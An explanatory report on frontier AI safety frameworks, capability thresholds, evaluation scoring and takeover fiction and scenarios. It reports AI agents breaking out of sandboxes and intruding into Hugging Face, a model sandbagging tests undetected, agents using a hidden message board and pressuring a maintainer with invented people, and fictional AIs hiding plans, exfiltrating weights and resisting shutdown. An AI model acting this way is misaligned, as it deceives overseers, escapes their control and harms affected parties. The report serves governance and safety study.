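OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five criteria to decide which abilities get a threshold with a firm consequence. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause in the same way without advanced AI, and either immediate or beyond repair. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The dollar figure is more than a hundred times the $1.4 billion at which bounded loss of control begins on Apollo's scale, so an agent could cause a national emergency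 without causing the severe harm that OpenAI's thresholds are designed to prevent.

### The wording of the three frameworks

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but appears not to have published a new version by early December. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, in effect since July 8, and the latest version of Google's framework is 3.1, from April 17. All three also cover biological and chemical weapons, which the table leaves out.

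| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | High: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI must have strong safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use. Critical: it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards. | No threshold | The model helps enough with "high impact cyber attacks" to add to the harm that Google expects "at severe scale". Google protects the weights better and reviews a safety case before release. |
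| Autonomy | Acting over a long period "without being directed by a human", or being able to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources". OpenAI lists only potential responses, such as a report on safeguards against misalignment. | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| Automated AI research | High: as useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Stronger security. Critical: "fully automated AI R&D", which OpenAI also takes to include a sustained fivefold speed-up. Halt, as for cyber. | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic plans security projects, logs of all critical development work and an outside review. | AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", or a model can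 "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI. Much stronger security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use. |
| Undermining human control | "Ability and propensity for the model to act to undermine safeguards". Potential response: make sure that the safeguards would still hold. | Widely used AI could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely. Anthropic reports on the risk and on its monitoring. | Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Regular risk assessments, with extra safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable. |

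A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Developers attach the firmest consequences to the abilities that are easiest to describe. OpenAI would halt development if a model became capable enough at cyberattacks or automated research, but it has no such rule for a model that can copy itself and resist shutdown. It tracked autonomy as a full category until 2025, when it downgraded most of it because it thought the ways autonomy could lead to severe harm were not yet well enough understood. Anthropic's first policy treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but in October 2024 the company made it a checkpoint that led only to more tests and faster preparation. Both companies made these changes before 2026, when agents hacked into test machines and installed working copies of models on them.

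Another gap in Google's cyber threshold is that it requires a review only before release for external use, not for internal use or further development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a rule like this would not have covered them. Google's thresholds for automated research and human control do apply to high-risk internal use.

Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold, yet the company restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. A company can evidently act on a danger its framework omits. But outsiders could not have used the framework to predict this decision, or to object if the company had decided otherwise.

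Vague wording causes problems even where a threshold exists. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High level for cyber is vague and the Critical level "sounds extremely high". He also pointed out that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. OpenAI reached the Critical level about 16 months after publishing it.

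### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were ready.

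On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are now mostly in the second group, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

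Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, it has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. Neither covers what seems the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one company is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

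The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it makes the commitment depend on information that Anthropic admits it often won't have. Every company in a race can also make the same argument at the same time.

In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must report on how its models tend to behave as well as what they can do, and must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must approve. These rules meaningfully improve what outsiders can learn about the risks, but they offer weaker protection than a promise to stop.

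The threshold for automated research has been hard to define. Part of Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which the company defines as two years' progress in one. If the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a doubled year. In July the company clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady. An AI company could therefore hand over much of its research to agents without crossing this part of the threshold.

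### Red lines and legal duties

Scientists have proposed limits of their own. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers named five red lines that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without human approval and help
- unduly increasing its own power
- helping people to build weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
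- misleading its developers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four

The list's line on cyberattacks concerns what a system can do, while its line on power concerns what a system actually does. A model that meets OpenAI's Critical level has very probably crossed the cyberattack line, even if it never attacks anyone. The researchers left the tests for later and had no authority to impose consequences. The group's 2025 statement, which Stix and colleagues quote, describes loss of control as AI systems coming to "operate outside of anyone's control", again without setting a measurable level.

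Lawmakers have required AI companies to set capability thresholds but have mostly let them choose what those thresholds are. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. That is a small sum for the largest AI companies, and fining companies for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to promise as little as possible.

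The laws may still have widened the risks that companies cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to explain how it meets these laws, includes risk tiers for loss of control. Its older *Preparedness Framework* has no tracked category of that name, but OpenAI (2026) says it is still the foundation of the company's approach.

### The first model at the Critical level

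OpenAI has declared that a model reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. It had rated its ChatGPT agent High for biological risk in July 2025, and in February 2026 it first released a model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. By September 1, it had concluded that the model met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and it released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

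OpenAI based its judgement on automated tests and expert assessments. In the expert assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. Two products are not obviously "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI had to use its discretion, and did so cautiously.

It is less clear that the threshold had the promised consequence. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August the company paused only those activities with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the two-week pause in training followed both the Hugging Face intrusion and the early evidence about Astra. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days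 before it declared the threshold reached. As far as these posts show, OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra because of the threshold. The framework's wording probably allows this, since OpenAI decides what the safeguards should be and must halt only until it has specified them.

However, the threshold did lead OpenAI to change how it ran and released Astra. From August 7, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not just during training and tests. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. It also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this also blocks some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own vulnerabilities. A threshold set too low would block such work for little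 benefit.

In its risk reports, Anthropic discusses whether it has crossed its thresholds. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had passed an early warning line for automated research. Google commits to less in its framework. It aims to share relevant information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

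### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Companies usually measure models' hacking ability with sets of practice tasks, and scores are rising quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, but a perfect score sets only a minimum for a model's ability. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers during training, so it built a replacement test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws.

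METR's time horizons are an attempt at a scale that doesn't fill up so quickly. METR has skilled people do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then tests a model on the same tasks and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

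METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 20, 2026) that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. It is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

A model with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily be trusted with 27 hours of work. If *β* is 1 (a value chosen for simplicity), the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 6 hours 45 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. The 99% figure is the relevant one for a company that wants to replace an engineer. If the concern is an agent that can try a thousand times unnoticed, the relevant tasks are well beyond 27 hours, where it succeeds only occasionally.

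None of the three frameworks uses a time horizon as a threshold, and a long horizon in software work is not dangerous in itself. But the doubling rate helps in judging how often companies need to test. Anthropic's risk reports are three to six months apart. At METR's rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. Google promises to review its framework at least once a year.

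This scale also has a practical limit, because people have to be timed on the tasks first. At the current rate, models will go from 27-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, the length of a working week, in about two months. To time three people on each of 50 week-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 6,000 hours of skilled work, and models might pass the new tasks soon after it had finished. Long projects are also harder to score, since there may be no single right answer to check them against.

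Low scores have also become harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection.

### How the scoring rule can decide the result

Suppose a company tests whether an agent can take over a practice network. The attack has five stages, and the agent passes each one 90% of the time. The company has decided that a score of 80% crosses the line. Whether the agent crosses it depends on how the company turns attempts into a score:

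| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the separate stages | 0.9 | 90% | Yes |
| All five stages in one attempt | 0.9⁵ | 59% | No |
| At least one full success in three attempts | 1 − (1 − 0.59)³ | 93% | Yes |
| Full success in all three attempts | 0.59³ | 21% | No |
| One attempt, with three tries at each stage | (1 − 0.1³)⁵ | 99.5% | Yes |

Every row describes the same agent, and the right rule depends on what the company is worried about. If the target's owner would notice the first failure and lock the agent out, the company should count single attempts. If the agent can fail unnoticed and try again, as many agents did during the attack on Hugging Face, the score for repeated tries is more realistic, and three tries may be far too few.

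The 93% figure also depends on the attempts being independent. If the agent fails because it lacks some knowledge, it will fail the same way every time. At the extreme, an agent that always succeeds on 59% of networks and never on the rest scores 59% however often it tries.

Repeated attempts can make a weak agent look strong. AISI's replication tests used a standard of at least one success in ten attempts, which an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of meeting. Small samples add more uncertainty. An agent that succeeds in six of ten runs could have a true success rate above or below the company's threshold. A framework that sets a level but no scoring rule therefore leaves much of the decision about whether an agent has reached it until after the results are in.

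### What thresholds miss

No one has worked out what level of ability makes loss of control possible, so the thresholds closest to it use words such as "plausible" and "cannot rule out". Such thresholds are easy to trigger, which is useful in a warning. But the companies have mostly committed to responding with reports and assessments. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that companies' measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and often consisted only of research they hoped to do.

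Even if each of an agent's skills is below its threshold, together they may let it break into one machine, pay for another and hide on both. OpenAI recognises part of this problem in its framework, warning that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could get around the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI's other protections depend on. But the framework defines dangerous replication as something a model does without using abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. An agent that copies itself by hacking, as in Palisade's experiment, would therefore count as a cyber risk, but it might not count under any category if its hacking were below the cyber threshold.

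A more basic objection is that most thresholds measure what a model can do and leave out what it tends to do. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the exercise that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Yet Astra is rated Critical, a higher capability rating than Sol's High, so the more capable model behaved better in this test. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, so the research model behind most of the intrusion never received that rating.

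There is still good reason to begin with ability, because a model's behaviour can change a great deal with its instructions and harness, and Astra's clean record covers only the situations OpenAI thought to simulate. Ability is a more stable guide to how much damage the model could do in other situations. It should determine how much evidence of good behaviour a company needs, and the newer rules are moving that way. Google can accept a model above its level for undermining control if it judges the model very unlikely to have the relevant propensities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model has crossed a capability threshold.

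Companies also judge themselves. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if the company's independent trust asks for it, or if a report both covers models above the automated research threshold and leaves out important information. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest Google framework, welcomes the new lower warning levels but criticises the framework's reliance on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

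Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure only what companies put in writing, so a careful company with a short document would do badly, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so it is hard to argue that higher scores were impractical.

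In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release and support independent assessments. An outside examiner would help most where a threshold is vaguely worded, because a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to interpret it in its own favor.

### Limiting access instead

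Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research avoid these problems by advising governments and companies to act on the decisions people already make about where to deploy a system and what affordances and permissions to give it.

The first step is to ask whether the setting is high-stakes, such as a power grid, a military system or AI research itself, and whether a failure there could spread to other systems. The second is to think through every action that each affordance makes possible, then apply the principle of least privilege. A more advanced system might also manipulate its users into granting it more access than it needs. None of this requires predicting what the next model will be able to do.

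Judged by the events of 2026, Apollo's approach does better than capability thresholds. A reviewer using it on OpenAI's sandboxes in April could have asked why a server that agents could reach had direct internet access. Asking the same question about the tests Irregular built for Anthropic would have exposed their open connections. A capability threshold would not have prompted that question in either case, because the dangerous access existed regardless of the model's rating.

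But a limit on access holds only if the agent cannot break it. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in the software meant to contain them, and a barrier that stopped last year's models may not stop Astra. To know how strong a barrier must be, a company has to know how good the model is at breaking barriers, which a cyber threshold is supposed to indicate. OpenAI used both methods with Astra. The test result triggered its response, much of which consisted of isolated environments and tighter limits on networks and tools.

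Thresholds also help a company resist the pressure that Stix and colleagues expect against any limit. A security team that has to argue for each restriction separately will lose some of those arguments to coworkers with deadlines. It is more likely to keep the restrictions if the company agreed beforehand that a certain test result makes them compulsory.

For open models, limits on access come too late, because whoever runs a copy chooses its affordances and permissions. The last useful moment to act is before the developer publishes the weights, and the decision then depends on what the model can do. Google's framework still allows the company to release the weights of a model above a threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

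## Fiction and written scenarios of AI takeover

Far more people have seen films about machines seizing control than have read an AI company's safety framework. Journalists and historians have credited two such films with influencing US presidents. Researchers have also begun to write takeover stories, as forecasts or arguments.

### Machines that take over in films

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear weapons and makes the computer impossible to interfere with. Colossus finds a Soviet counterpart, links up with it and threatens to fire missiles when people disobey. It aims to end war and decides that it must rule people to do so. It already controls the weapons, so it doesn't have to break into any system. Its creator notices the danger early, but no one manages to stop it.

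*WarGames* (1983) begins with a drill in which many officers refuse to launch nuclear missiles, so the military gives the job to WOPR, a computer that constantly plays simulated wars. A teenager looking for new computer games reaches it by telephone, guesses a password and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR tries to win and cannot tell the game from reality. Officers mistake the false data it puts on their screens for a Soviet attack. Switching WOPR off would launch the missiles, so the teenager and WOPR's designer make it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

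In the *Terminator* films (1984 onwards), Skynet is a military network that becomes conscious. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war to protect itself. People notice the takeover at once, but too late to stop it. Human fighters resist Skynet, and time travellers try to prevent anyone from building it.

The Entity, in the two most recent *Mission: Impossible* films (2023 and 2025), is closest to an agent acting through ordinary software. It breaks into intelligence and financial networks, fakes what people see and hear, recruits human helpers and finally takes over the nuclear weapons of one country after another. Governments know about it but mostly want to own it. A small team of spies traps it on a storage device.

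### Scenarios written as forecasts

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. The AI Futures Project started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, then scrapped the result and began again. In a 2026 interview on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, co-author Eli Lifland explains the plot and the choices behind it.

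In the scenario "AI 2027", models built by a fictional company called OpenBrain almost fully automate programming in early 2027, and China steals the weights of the best one. The models then improve their successors, and within about a year they outperform the best humans at every cognitive task. They also gradually develop goals of their own. Staff see signs that the models are sabotaging safety research, and somebody leaks a memo about it to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

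In the AI Futures Project's scenario, if the committee votes to keep racing, the models align their successors with their own goals, and companies and governments give them ever more authority because they are capable. The American and Chinese AI systems make a deal that appears to end the arms race but serves only themselves. In 2030, once robots can maintain everything the AI needs, the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts down its misaligned model, Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, and switches to a design whose chain of thought people can read.

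AI 2027 treats its race ending as more likely than its good ending. The good ending depends partly on luck, because its writers could not find one that seemed politically realistic and would still work if making AI safe took longer than a few months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, include a shorter story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their fictional AI, Sable, has odd preferences that its training produced unintentionally. It hides its plans from the company that built it, copies its weights out of the company's systems, and gathers money, computing power and human helpers. Hardly anyone notices, nothing stops it, and everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the ending and present the events leading to it as invented. The story therefore illustrates their argument but isn't evidence for it, because a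 reader who doubts the ending cannot test it against invented details.

### What the date in the title meant

At publication, each author thought the most likely year was close to 2027, but their medians were later. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. It can fall well after the most likely year if the event might also take decades.

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner article *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. According to Longterm Wiki, they objected to such coverage in a reply and said they had never been confident of 2027. But lead author Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledged that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

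The estimates soon moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its next update, AI Futures Project (2026) shortened its timelines slightly again. Revising a forecast in both directions as evidence comes in is good practice, but it also shows that a single date should not be given much weight.

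### The stories and the events of 2026

| Story or events | One mind or many? | Motive | Sudden or gradual? | Unseen or recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | Two machines acting as one | To end war by ruling people | Sudden | Open, the machine announces its demands |
| *WarGames* | One | To win a game | Sudden | Visible, but mistaken for a Soviet attack |
| *Terminator* | One | To survive | Sudden | Noticed too late |
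| *Mission: Impossible* | One, with human helpers | Survival and power | Gradual, then sudden | Hidden at first, later known to governments |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Many copies, later in league with a rival AI | To gain power and resources for their own sake | Gradual, over about three years | Staff see warnings, officials overrule them |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | Copies of one model working together | Odd preferences left by training | Gradual, then sudden | Mostly unseen |
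| Public record of 2026 | Hundreds of agents that cooperated, argued and vetoed one another at Hugging Face, mostly single agents elsewhere | Mainly to finish or pass a test | Weeks of small steps, then hours | Mostly logged, but often unread |

None of these stories depends on hatred, although people often remember them that way. Even Skynet attacks because its operators are trying to switch it off. The films are unrealistic in giving the machine a single will and near-perfect skill. At Hugging Face, most of the agents' recorded actions failed, and one agent stopped another from emailing a stranger because it considered doing so manipulative. The endings also differ, since staff dealt with the real intrusions by ending test runs, revoking credentials and rebuilding servers.

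*WarGames* comes closest to the real events. Its computer, WOPR, is trying to win and treats the real world as part of a simulation. Claude agents did the same in 2026, although later experiments suggested that for at least one of them, the belief that it was in a simulation was partly an excuse. The film's break-in is also realistic. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare, the screenwriters worried that a military computer would be closed to public phone lines. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, told them that officers left a connection open so they could work from home. The test environments built for Anthropic also had a connection that should have been closed.

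Other works also got some things right. Colossus talks to its counterpart in a language its makers cannot follow, and OpenAI's agents similarly used a message board that the company's leaders did not know about. The Entity relies on deceived humans, much as an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. In *AI 2027*, people see a warning and carry on, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on June 27. However, there is still no public case of an AI system secretly training its successor to share its goals, which the scenario's race ending requires.

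This comparison cannot show whether the scenarios are right about later systems. In *AI 2027*, early models also misbehave clumsily and only later develop coherent goals of their own. Crude cheating in 2026 therefore fits both that scenario and the view that models will never get further than crude cheating.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after its US release. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, had arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan, whom he had known since childhood. Four days later, at a meeting about nuclear missiles and arms talks, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Kaplan recounts that Vessey replied a week later, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

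In Kaplan's account, the question led to studies and meetings that resulted in National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed on September 17, 1984. The directive put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of protecting computer systems across the government and, in Kaplan's reading, far beyond it.

The first part of this story is well supported. A schedule memo from The White House (1983) confirms that Reagan met congressional leaders on June 8. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who attended the screening, confirms that Reagan later raised the film with members of Congress (MEL Magazine, *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*).

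The link to the directive is weaker. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a September draft, survives with a CIA routing sheet explaining its origin. A National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite President Jimmy Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. According to the sheet, adding computers "significantly changes" the scope of the policy. The timing and the addition of computers fit Kaplan's account, but neither the September draft nor the sheet mentions the film.

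The government also had other reasons to act. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), justifies the policy by citing interception and unauthorised access by foreign powers, terrorists and criminals. When the directive became public, The Harvard Crimson (1984) attributed it to intelligence reports of Soviet eavesdropping on the space shuttle and other programmes. Kaplan himself writes that Ware had warned about networked computers in 1967 and that the NSA set up a computer security centre under Carter.

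The film probably brought a known problem to the president's attention and may have helped get computers into a policy that officials would have revised anyway. Without it, the directive might have come later or covered less, but officials would probably still have done something. The effect also faded. Congress soon took away the NSA's new powers over civilian computers, and Kaplan writes that when the problem returned a dozen years later, senior officials did not remember the directive.

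The available evidence doesn't fully support claims about the film's effect on nuclear weapons. David Scott Lewis, the hacker who partly inspired the film's hero, told MEL Magazine that it led both superpowers to take weapons systems offline and put more humans in charge, but he gave no evidence. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, but as a loyal former aide he has some reason to deny it.

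*WarGames* also featured in the debate over the first federal laws against hacking. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* reports that lawmakers watched clips of the film at their hearings. BRG's *Nervous System* describes a real case that lawmakers also had before them, that of the 414s, a group of young people who broke into computers across the country. One of them, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, testified before a House committee in September 1983. The U.S. Senate's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), the committee report on the main anti-hacking law, cites the group's intrusions. The break-ins gave Congress a reason to legislate and the film gave members a shared picture of the problem, but their influence is hard to separate because Patrick was a fan of *WarGames*.

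### Biden and the Entity

There is much less evidence for the story about President Joe Biden, who signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, an Associated Press article, report that Biden had watched the first of the two *Mission: Impossible* films at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. Reed said that "if he hadn't already been concerned" about AI, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

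Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" the order. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, made a stronger claim. Reed had said neither, and his remark implies that Biden was probably already worried.

The dates also count against the stronger versions. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings before the order, including one in San Francisco in June 2023, before the film's US release on July 12. The Cabinet and the president's science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. Biden also saw fake images of himself and his dog, and heard voice cloning that needed only three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien link those fakes to the order's section on labelling AI-generated content, but they don't link any part of the order to the film. The film may have added to Biden's concern, but there is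 no evidence that it changed the order.

### Evidence that stories change beliefs

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed 1,078 British adults. A quarter thought that AI meant robots, and AI becoming more powerful than humans was among the best known of eight common narratives. This suggests that the public's picture of AI resembles the one in films, but not that it came from them.

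Karim Nader, Paul Toprac and colleagues surveyed Americans for *Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Through Entertainment Media* (2022). Respondents who considered AI in entertainment realistic were more likely to picture AI as an apocalyptic robot or an emotional partner than as a threat to jobs or a surveillance tool. Entertainment may have shaped these views, but people who already fear robots may also find films about them more convincing.

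To measure the effect of a film, researchers would have to assign people at random to watch it or something else, and question them again weeks later. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who are worried would take about 1,600 people in each group. Even then, most of the comparison group would have grown up with *Terminator*, so the experiment would measure the effect of one more film rather than of films in general.

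Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Other forecasters estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave estimates about three times as high, although a break after an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. A plausible cause makes an outcome easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for probability. Readers of detailed takeover stories are likely to make the same mistake.

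### Ridicule, distraction and rehearsal

The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction*, a summary of a podcast episode, argues that people dismiss the risk of rogue AI because they associate it with Hollywood. It describes a sudden rebellion as among the least likely dangers. It argues that people will more probably hand over decisions gradually because AI is convenient and profitable, and that this prospect causes less alarm because it makes a poor film plot.

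The objection about distraction is the stronger of the two. Someone expecting a takeover like Skynet's may not worry about an office that can no longer pay pensions without its AI system. But the Center also relies on drama when it cites Anthropic's staged blackmail tests as part of its evidence that uncontrollable AI is "already here".

David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, thinks a serious film can reduce ridicule of its subject. He told MEL Magazine that scientists advised on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects heading for Earth, partly to overcome the "giggle factor", and that public hearings followed. His research is good evidence of the scientists' intentions, but weaker evidence of the films' effects. A film can also prompt both ridicule and serious attention at once. Some members of Congress suppressed smiles while Reagan explained the plot of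 *WarGames*, but his question got a serious answer.

Written scenarios also make disagreements specific. A reader of *AI 2027* can object to the theft of the weights or the committee's vote, not just to the general claim that "AI might take over". Lifland hopes that a story will feel more urgent to a wide audience than an abstract argument would. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. This probably won the scenario many readers, but good prose can make a weak step in the argument easier to miss.

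Lifland describes a difficulty in choosing what to include in a scenario. Suppose some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A scenario that always follows the most likely outcome will never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one over five years is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%. A realistic scenario must therefore contain surprises, although each particular surprise will probably be wrong. In *AI 2027*, for example, the authors gave the AI's goal only about a 10% or 20% chance of being right, but they had to choose something.

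Several scenarios that differ in one or two assumptions are more useful than a single vivid one. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, and questions whether the company could shut down Agent-4 as easily as in the original slowdown ending.

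## How news reports describe AI agents, and what the public concludes

In the summer of 2026, many journalists covering real intrusions by AI agents used words familiar from films, writing that the agents had "escaped", "gone rogue" or got "out of control". Each expression implies something about what the agent wanted or what its operators could do, and the record supports some of these implications better than others.

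### Three loaded words

"Escaped" implies that someone had confined the agent and that it got past the barrier. The word fits OpenAI's agents, which exploited flaws in a package server to reach the internet. It is wrong for the Claude agents in Anthropic's four incidents, which found an open connection, and for the agents in AISI's test, which had permission to go online. "Escaped" also suggests that the model itself moved, but as far as anyone has disclosed, the weights stayed in place and only commands and data crossed the boundary. A reader who pictures a program loose on the internet will think the agent was much harder to stop than it was.

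Experts disagree about whether to call the agents "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejects the word: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, accepts it for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had malicious goals of its own. Hobbhahn's view fits the facts better, because the agents did not simply do as they were told. Under their instructions, getting the flag by another route would count as failure. But nobody has found that they had any goal beyond their own and one another's success in the test.

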